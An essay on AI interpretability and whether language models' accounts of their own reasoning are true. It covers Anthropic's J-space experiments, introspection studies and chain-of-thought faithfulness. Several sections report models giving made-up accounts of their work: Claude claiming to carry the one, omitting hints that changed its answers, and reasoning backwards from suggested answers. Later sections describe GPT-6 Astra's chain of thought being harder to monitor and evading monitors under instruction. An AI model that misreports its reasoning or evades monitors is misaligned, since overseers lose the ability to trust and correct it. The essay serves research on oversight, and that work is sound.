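The researchers tested whether swapping the "spider" vector changed the answer only because that vector contained a little of the answer "8". They compared swaps of the unspoken step with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier. Both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth if swaps of the unspoken step had worked only by changing the answer directly.

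On 50 questions that each involve one unspoken step, swapping that step for another made the model rank the answer matching the new step first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens therefore finds something the models often use, but it also misses a good deal.

The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then 49. This resembles Ericsson and Simon's account of mental arithmetic, in which people can report the intermediate results but not how they remembered the facts they used. The lens likewise shows the 21 but not how the model added 4 and 17.

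A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, researchers replaced the model's internal vector for "France" with the one for "China", and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses this example, which is one of the more successful ones. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap made the expected answer the model's top choice in 76 (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Perhaps the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the representation of "three" that it computes with does not match the vector for the word.

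### What reaches the model's reports

The J-lens vector for a concept captures only part of how a model represents it. To get a fuller representation, the researchers recorded the model's activation after a request such as "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

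In an experiment on reports, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-space part of each concept or the remainder, scaled to the same size. They ran a similar comparison on 90 questions with an unspoken step, but extracted the concepts slightly differently.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five reports | New answer first in unspoken reasoning |
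|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

When the researchers stopped the remainder from bringing the concept back into the J-space at a later layer, the remainder's small effect on reports disappeared, along with most of its effect on reasoning (last row).

Gurnee and colleagues selected J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model writes, so swapping these vectors was already likely to change the model's reports, as they acknowledge. The results for reasoning are stronger evidence, because the vectors were not selected for their role in steps that the model never writes down.

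Another experiment comes closer to an introspective report, a statement about one's own internal state that the state itself causes. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they injected the vector for "lightning" while the model read the question, it reported lightning and did not write the word elsewhere in its answer. The same thing happened with most of the concepts they tried. But when they injected nothing and began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model read the prompt. The experiment is good evidence that the content of a report can come from the J-space, but weaker evidence that the model can tell whether anyone has interfered with it.

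### Fluent Spanish and the length of a line

If the J-space is like a human workspace, a model should be able to use information for routine tasks without drawing on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations as it read the question that followed.

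After researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model identified the language of a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the country's currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Before the swap, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tests, so finding a word in the J-space does not prove that the model is using it for the task at hand.

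The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. To break lines in the right place when continuing such a passage, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. When the task was only to continue the text, the model broke its lines at about the right column, yet the lens showed almost no numbers. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where the line ended.

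When they asked the model how long the lines of one passage were, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The same change now made it answer 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the count, the model answered F, for "forty-six", and after the change it answered S, for "sixty-five". It never wrote a number in this task, but numbers appeared in the lens at even more positions than before, presumably because the model had to hold the count while working out how to spell it.

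The character count is therefore a clear case of processing that a model can report only when asked. Asking did not help most of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers in this way, but they had the harder task of explaining a choice. The model had to state a fact about the text, not explain why it had ended a line where it did. An auditor may be able to find out what information a model has by asking, but the experiment does not show that asking would reveal how the model used it.

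### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed most of the J-space's contents at once (ablation). At each token, they deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the components for any of the model's ten most likely next words, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from writing its answer. They tested three strengths of ablation, which covered different ranges of layers.

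At the strongest ablation, accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to near zero. The model remained fluent, and its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. When a prediction did change, it was often because the original prediction depended on something the model had to infer from context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The ablated model gave a plausible but more generic continuation.

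The researchers also ran a battery of fourteen tasks. Under heavy ablation, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at these:

- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- finding the odd one out
- copying an answer out of a passage
- judging whether a text was positive or negative
- judging whether a sentence was grammatical

It fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 at these:

- questions with an unspoken step
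- completing analogies
- decoding a simple cipher
- summarising
- translating
- answering trivia questions without a list of options
- writing sonnets

Anthropic's summary describes the losses as "higher-order cognitive functions". That description fits analogies but fits trivia less clearly, and many people would find a multiple-choice exam harder than some of the tasks the model lost. The losses seem to fall more on tasks that require producing an answer from inferred content than on tasks that require choosing or finding one. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks need the J-space, and suggest that an automatic task in a language model could be defined as one that doesn't need it. That would be a reasonable definition, but anyone who adopted it could no longer cite the survival of automatic tasks as evidence for the theory.

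Arithmetic gave the most practically useful result. Ablation harmed the model's answers to school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Within a single pass through the layers, the model has to hold an intermediate result such as 42 in its activations, where ablation can delete it. Once the model has written "42", it can read the number from the text at every later token, and it then only has to do one short step at a time.

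The model therefore relies on its written reasoning, at least for problems too long to solve in one pass. Nanda thinks chains of thought are so useful for monitoring because models need to write down these intermediate steps. He expects this need to shrink as larger models can do more in a single pass. Even now, the ablation result shows only that the written steps help the model reach its answer, not that they include everything that influenced the answer.

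### What the lens misses

The lens can show only concepts that a single token can express. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to connect. An idea with no convenient word may not appear. The lens also lists words without grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all be present with no indication of how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and don't know whether these contain noise or content they have failed to recognise.

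The noise in the early layers is also hard to interpret. Those layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there because it estimates each layer's effect on the final layer by simple multiplication, despite all the computation in between. A test that did not rely on the lens suggests that something does change about a third of the way through the model. The researchers blended the inputs for two country names and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about the point where the lens becomes readable, they settled close to one country or the other.

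Nobody yet knows how information enters the J-space. This limits transparency, because a researcher can find from its contents that a model represented "spider" without learning what led it to do so. Similarly, an applicant who learned that a bank's model had represented "risky" would still not know why.

Anthropic was also studying its own products. It chose the tasks, and outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude's weights. The company released code for the method and invited outside comments, which helps. But Dehaene and Naccache had their own reason to welcome the result, because it appears to support a theory they helped develop.

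### How close the likeness is

Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see the same division as in people, with deliberate reasoning using the workspace and routine processing happening outside it. They are also impressed that the J-space emerged during training without anyone designing it, and suggest that a workspace may be a general solution for flexible thought. They also list several differences. The table combines their comparison with details from Gurnee and colleagues.

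| | Human workspace, according to the theory | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Report | People can put its contents into words | The model can too, and the researchers selected it for this |
| Capacity | Working memory usually holds three or four items | About 25 active vectors, but perhaps one or two ideas per layer |
| Entry | Sudden, all or nothing | Sudden in the test with blended country names |
| Physical basis | Neurons with long connections across the brain | Directions in the same units that do other processing |
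| Sustaining a thought | Loops between brain regions | One pass through the layers per token; longer reasoning needs written text |
| Access to the recent past | Fades within seconds | Attention can retrieve earlier parts of the text |
| Body and lasting memory of events | Both | Neither |

The Anthropic team carried out some of the further tests that Dehaene and Naccache suggested. In one, the model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex helps people suppress an automatic response.

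Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study consciousness and moral status in AI, are more cautious in their part of the commentary. They accept that models have a privileged set of representations, available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one connected system, because each representation might influence the rest of the network by its own route. A workspace in the full sense would also have to link specialised modules, and Gurnee and colleagues do not show that Claude contains any. Butlin and colleagues add that J-lens vectors might seem unusually influential because the lens selects vectors with large effects.

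There is some evidence of shared machinery. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that best relayed J-lens vectors. Switching them off cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads caused no comparable drop. Butlin and colleagues find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the heads may carry only some of the J-space.

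These findings don't settle whether Claude feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues study what philosophers call access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning, speech and action. Subjective experience is a separate concept, though some researchers, including Dehaene and Naccache, doubt that the two are distinct in reality. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated part of the J-space, models described their own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. They did the same when describing an imagined person waiting for bad news, so the change is little evidence of whether the models had any experience to describe. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the study, likewise concludes that the work neither demonstrates subjective experience nor rules it out.

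### Results on other companies' models

In the most informative replication so far, Nanda and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights are public. They had an advance copy of the paper and used 25 short prompts instead of 1,000. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the individual results were mixed.

Swapping J-lens vectors changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. Instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. The division into early, middle and late layers appeared again but was less clean. The best results came from a multilingual test. In the original version, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English word "big", and swapping it for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Similar swaps worked on Qwen.

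The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may reflect mistakes by his team or the use of a weaker model. The result for questions like the spider one was unclear. Swapping the unspoken step changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better, so the sceptic's explanation, which Anthropic had ruled out for Claude, remains possible here. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related.

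Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool built in partnership with Anthropic, shows "spiders" at the top of the list when a Qwen model answers the question about webs. It also offers lenses for ten more open models. The tool makes it easier for outsiders to inspect these models, but a readable word is weaker evidence than a successful swap. *JLence*, a set of programs based on the method's description, applies it to four small Qwen and Gemma models on a single laptop. The finding that a lens can read unspoken concepts probably applies to many language models. The claim that those concepts do the reasoning is much better supported in Claude than in any other model.

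### What this means for the equal-standard view

These experiments strengthen one part of the comparison with people. Claude can draw on a small part of its processing for its reports but not on the larger remainder, and the boundary shifts with the task. Processing that a language model can't report is therefore no sign that the model works in a wholly alien way. People can't report all of their own processing and, on this evidence, neither can models, so a demand that a model report everything it computes can't be met.

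The likeness does not extend to most of the systems in the disputes over bail, credit and medical care. HART could not report any of its processing, and the small loan network can't either, because neither produces statements about itself. People who defend such a system by pointing out that judges can't report all their thinking overlook that judges can report some of it.

Even for language models, the finding covers only what a model could report and doesn't show that the model will report it truthfully. A state can be available for report and go unmentioned, as when Sonnet 4.5's J-space held "nine" and "seven" while the model wrote about a painting. A model asked to explain itself can also give a plausible account that has little to do with what it did, as Claude did when it claimed to have carried the one.

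## Whether a model's account of its reasoning is true

If language models could explain themselves truthfully, a bank could meet a demand for reasons by asking its model why it refused an applicant, without inspecting the network or rerunning it on altered data. But a model's explanation can be false. For example, Claude said it carried the one when adding 36 and 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation and found that Claude had used a different method.

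### Two paths to 95

The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things. They therefore trained a replacement model to imitate Claude using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt. To test a trace, they altered features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the trace predicted.

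Claude worked out the size of the sum and its last digit separately:

- The rough path used approximate values. A feature for adding a number near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed into one for a sum near 92.
- The exact path ignored size. A feature for a number ending in 9 led to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which led to one for a sum ending in 5.

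The two paths together give the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92, so Claude could get the tens digit right without carrying. Neither path is enough alone, since many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features active. Claude's account was partly right, because it did combine the 6 and the 9 using a memorised table, but it seems to have made up the carrying. The researchers can't rule out a carry in the part of the computation they failed to capture, and they say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

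The researchers have good evidence that the feature for 6 and 9 affects Claude's answers, because Claude also uses it outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the answer was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

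The false explanation makes sense given how Claude learned. Its training text contains many explanations of addition by people who carry the one, so a model that predicts such text well will learn to write that explanation. It learns to add separately, as training adjusts its weights until the sums come out right, and no human text describes the method that results. Ordinary training on text never compares the explanation with the method, so it does not penalise a mismatch. Someone who knew nothing about Claude would also have guessed that it carried the one, so by Nisbett and Wilson's test, the explanation would not have been evidence of self-knowledge even if it had been correct.

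### What a true report requires

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for an introspective report:

1. Accuracy: the model describes its internal state correctly.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: the state influences the description from inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
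4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as its own state before or while describing it, and does not merely turn the state into words.

Claude's claim that it carried the one fails the accuracy criterion. A model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate, but it may fail the grounding criterion if the model learned to say so in training and did not consult its own workings. If a model infers that it is preoccupied with the sea because it has mentioned the sea in every sentence, its account fails the internality criterion, since anyone reading the text could conclude the same.

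The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because that word is now the most likely. In that case, it would not have known its state until it wrote the word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unusual thought. To answer yes, it needs some sign that its state is abnormal, beyond a tendency to write a particular word. He treats this as indirect evidence and says he has not directly demonstrated metacognitive representations.

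### Planting a concept

To test whether a model's report is true, researchers need to know the model's state without relying on the report. Lindsey created the state himself, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they injected "lightning". He told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added a list of numbers representing a concept such as bread to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, noticed the injection before writing the word, and answered coherently.

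Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. Other released Claude models did worse. None of the released models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Models that had completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict text, often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected and did no better than chance overall.

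A yes from Opus 4.1 in this experiment is therefore much more informative than a no. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and the model says no in the 80% of injected trials where it does not succeed. After a no, there is still a 44% chance that the trial contained an injection. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3% by the rule of three, and even at that rate a yes would be right 87% of the time.

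Some answers denied any injected thought even though the concept had affected their wording. One such answer, given after an injection of "ocean", added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model also did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept itself.

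In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 answered that the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as its own. It evidently checked its earlier state, which participants who defended a switched photograph mostly failed to do. The result also shows that anyone able to alter that state can make the model claim an intention it never had.

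### What the model detects

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that reports in the injection experiment depend on something inside the model, but they dispute what the model detects. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" is true exactly when "something is unusual" is true, so a model that was only sensitive to irregularity in general would give the same answers. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activation values grew too large could also detect injections without monitoring its own states in any interesting sense.

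To separate these explanations, the researchers added trials that did not change the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. They used models with public weights because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Claude's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they often classed the new trials as injections too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

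The first result is less damaging than it looks, because a prompt that tells a model to be obsessed with bread presumably does make its activations represent bread, and the model had no way to say that the prompt was the cause. The failure with three possible answers is harder to discount, but it does not show that Claude would also fail.

Opus 4.1 also names the injected concept, which it could not do just by detecting that something was unusual. But the injection makes the model more likely to produce the relevant word, so it might detect that something is unusual and then name whatever comes most easily. That would fail Lindsey's last criterion, and his experiments do not rule it out. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for introspection in this strong sense is insufficient, not that models lack it.

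Singh and colleagues found a simpler problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model saw descriptions of people's actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and then had to label new ones. For one kind of label, a basic classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model or better, so success did not require knowledge of the activations, although it had seemed to. For another kind, Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text no longer predicted them, and the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the most common label.

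### Evidence from smaller models

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. They argue that, by Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects an internal change is introspecting if the change causes the report from inside the model and the model does more than put the change into words. In a study from September, they gave three small models a text with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one or none of them, and asked which position had changed. They scored the first piece of the answer so that the models could not get clues from their own writing.

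| Model | Task | Correct when there was an injection | False alarms when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Notice and name the concept | About 20% | None in 100 trials |
| Other released Claude models | Notice and name the concept | Lower | None in 100 trials |
| Gemma 3 12B | Find the position | 66% | 12% |
| Qwen3 4B | Find the position | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Find the position | 44% | 37% |

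Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so the small models clearly detected something. But finding one of ten positions is easier than naming an unknown concept, and Zou and colleagues had chosen the 300 concepts that each model located best. The false alarm rate also varied widely with the wording. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama reported a change in 87% of the trials that had none.

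Two of their controls are evidence against the simplest kind of alarm. Random disturbances of the same size did not help the models find the position, so the models were not just detecting large numbers. Replacing the labelled word with the concept's name, without an injection, did not produce the effect either. But a single odd word is a milder manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed, so this control does not fully answer Singh and colleagues.

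Zou and colleagues also found a group of 32 attention heads, which they call gate heads, that influenced whether a model reported any change. One or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. The researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%. When the researchers instead reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model reported fewer changes, even though the router heads still had the location. A model can therefore contain information about a change and still answer that nothing happened.

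Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found an extreme case of this gap between information and report. He gave ordinary test questions to eight open models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion weights, altered something inside each model on some runs, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. The models did about as well as guessing, with an AUC of 0.5007 (chance is 0.5). But a simple classifier that read the activations could tell altered runs from normal ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. When Ferrara trained a model to report such changes, it classified all 200 test runs correctly.

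One of the eight, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its answers were uninformative. Its stated confidence was lower after an alteration, but this was only a weak signal, with an AUC of 0.647.

Ferrara and Zou and colleagues tested models of similar size but reached opposite conclusions, most likely because Zou and colleagues chose the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best, while Ferrara altered a wider range of components. Small models can apparently report some disturbances in favourable conditions, but they have no general ability to report whether their computation has changed.

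### Reporting what mattered in a decision

A borrower refused a loan wants to know how much the arrears counted, rather than whether someone planted a concept in the bank's model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports of how much a factor counted by training Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had five hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cared about the noise and the price of a washing machine. The researchers drew these preferences at random, so the model could not infer them from common sense, and trained it only on the resulting choices.

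They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how much each attribute mattered, and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. Early in training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report its preferences accurately although nobody had trained it to do so.

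This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to learn a model's true reasons by asking it. But smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well without learning to report their preferences, and two of them tended to report the opposite of their true preferences. A bank therefore could not tell from the quality of a model's decisions whether its reports were accurate.

Atkinson and colleagues propose testing a model's reports by examining its internals. They compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not, measuring how far the same parts of each model drove both its choices and its reports. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. The test can be done without reading the reports, but it requires access to the model's weights, so a customer who can only ask the model questions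 could not use it.

### Translating activations into English

If a model's activations contain information that the model does not report, researchers might read the activations instead. Anthropic has tried to make this easy with natural language autoencoders, which use two modified copies of a model. One copy turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation more accurately. In three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

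In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that this score tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify a state correctly and still be wrong about what the state does. They imagine a description with two claims about a state: that apologetic words such as "sorry" activate it, and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently. The claim about apologetic words may be all that the second copy needs to rebuild the activation. If the other claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score might hardly change.

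Their argument is conceptual, but Anthropic's measurements give it some support. Removing a true claim about the input text from a description usually made the rebuilt activation less accurate than it was after removing a false one. But false claims on a related subject helped more than unrelated ones, so a claim can improve the score by being close to the truth, even if it is false. The share of invented claims did not fall during training.

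The descriptions may still be mostly true. In one test, Anthropic's researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a state that seemed to plan the end of a rhyming line. They rebuilt the activation from each version and applied the difference to the model. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. This is decent evidence that the state influenced the rhyme, but it comes from changing the model and observing the result, not from the English description or its score.

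### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought has an advantage over an explanation that a model gives after its answer, because the model can use the chain of thought to reach the answer. The chain of thought could still leave out whatever determined that answer.

Researchers test whether a model's account of its reasoning is true by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Some switches happen by chance, so they also need to estimate how often the model would have changed its answer without the hint.

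In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged a set of worked examples so that the correct answer was always the first option. Models followed the pattern, even to wrong answers, and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. A model can therefore write pages of reasoning and omit what changed its answer. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so these rates are not estimates for current systems.

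An omission is not necessarily deceptive, because the hint may have influenced the model through processing it can't report, as the position of the stockings influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. The model may instead have used the hint knowingly and left it out. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, and it covers only influences that researchers thought to plant.

Tracing has also revealed steps that Claude appears to have made up. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step Claude described, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it. If the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it, choosing intermediate steps that led there. A reader who checked those steps might find each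 one plausible without realising that Claude had started from the answer.

### Reasoning that a model needs to write

A chain of thought is more trustworthy if the model could not have solved the problem without it. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) draws this distinction for medicine. A model may have to write out its steps to diagnose a mysterious illness, but when it recognises an obvious abnormality in an x-ray, it may give an explanation only because it has learned to. The next version of the model could stop giving these explanations, or the model could keep giving explanations unrelated to its decisions.

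Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. If they cut a chain of thought short or insert an error and the answer stays the same, the model did not need the text they changed. Šekrst and Geld note that the answer often stayed the same in experiments from 2023. But when Gurnee and colleagues removed most of the J-space, Claude did much better at school maths if it could write out its steps. The same model may need written steps for a long calculation but not for 36 + 59.

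This makes a chain of thought better at exposing some kinds of misconduct than others. A model planning a complicated attack will probably need to write down parts of the plan, but a model could mark down applicants from certain postcodes without any such plan, while writing a sensible paragraph about income. Massachusetts General Hospital gives a similar warning about systems whose explanations look appropriate for each patient but whose recommendations, across patients, depend on insurance status or zip code. An auditor would find this bias by comparing many patients rather than by reading the explanations more carefully.

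A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to solve a problem. The model may rely on the written steps but also use a hint to choose between two answers without mentioning it. Training that rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

For safety, a chain of thought has to let a reader notice when a model is doing something it shouldn't. Monitorability measures how well it does this. Even a chain of thought that omits many influences can reveal that a model is planning to cheat, and investigators have made good use of such incomplete text.

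When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026, it warned of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

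OpenAI's findings that Astra could evade monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. The company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in apparently unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the distinction between reasoning a model needs to write out to do a task and reasoning it merely tends to write out. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

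Even if a newer model misbehaves less often, more cases may go undetected. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 runs and its monitor catches 9, missing 1. If a newer model misbehaves in only 5 of 1,000 runs but the monitor catches 3, it misses 2. OpenAI's reassurance about Astra's behaviour also depends partly on evaluations, which are less convincing if a model can detect that it is being evaluated.

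Fortune (2026) discusses reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that can pass activations through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. This lets a model do more computation without writing anything down. The experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could not follow models' reasoning at all. They did not claim that looping had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

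OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares some of this concern. Gizmodo notes that he co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Such a standard would need tests in which the examiners already know what the model did, because readers can't tell from a fluent chain of thought what it leaves out.

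## Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

A loan officer and a language model can each give a confident but false account of why they refused an applicant. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people should ask machines for the same kind of reasons they ask of each other. That conclusion depends on the premise that a property which does not disqualify a person cannot by itself disqualify a machine. Someone could accept the psychological evidence that people give false accounts of their own reasons and still reject this premise. Opacity might be more dangerous in a machine, or people might tolerate it in each other only because they can do so little about it.

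### When the stated reason leaves out the fault

In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people. Its automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor gave a false reading of the plane's angle, the system pushed the nose down. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the crash to argue that explaining a system's decision by its reasons is sometimes not enough. On Dennett's intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. An engineer who knew only that could not prevent another crash. Many designs could have produced the same "belief", and the engineer would also need to know that this one let a single faulty sensor bring down the plane.

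They call this the argument from determination, because an algorithm's design determines its output. It has four steps:

1. In some cases, only an explanation of the design shows why an algorithm went wrong.
2. Decisions with serious consequences should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Zerilli and colleagues accept this too.
3. Explanations of this kind are often feasible for algorithms but rarely for people, because nobody knows in enough detail how the brain produces beliefs and intentions.
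4. By default, then, people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from each other.

Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign an algorithm but cannot easily rewire a brain, so they are more responsible for what their algorithms do than for what other people do. They allow exceptions to the default of a higher standard for algorithms, for example if that standard would keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field where it could lead to a breakthrough.

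Günther and Kasirzadeh also consider the objection that some human behaviour needs a design explanation as well. For example, a neurological disorder can make a person shout obscenities without wanting to insult anyone, and the disorder explains the shouting better than any belief or desire could. They reply that such explanations matter for people in principle but are often unavailable in practice.

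Defenders of the equal-standard view can accept most of this. Crash investigators need to know about the design, but Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with how to justify a decision to the people it affects. After a human error, investigators also look beyond the person's stated reasons to factors such as fatigue or poor training. And an engineer could recognise the flaw in the 737 by reading its design. A neural network's design is much less informative, since a description of its layers and units would not reveal that it had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

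Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns systems that work as intended. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of a pixel. One of the quantities it computes is

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is one of the inputs. This quantity may help the network to recognise dogs very accurately, but nobody can translate it into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Günther and Kasirzadeh call a system a proper black box if people have no access to its "reasons" in this sense.

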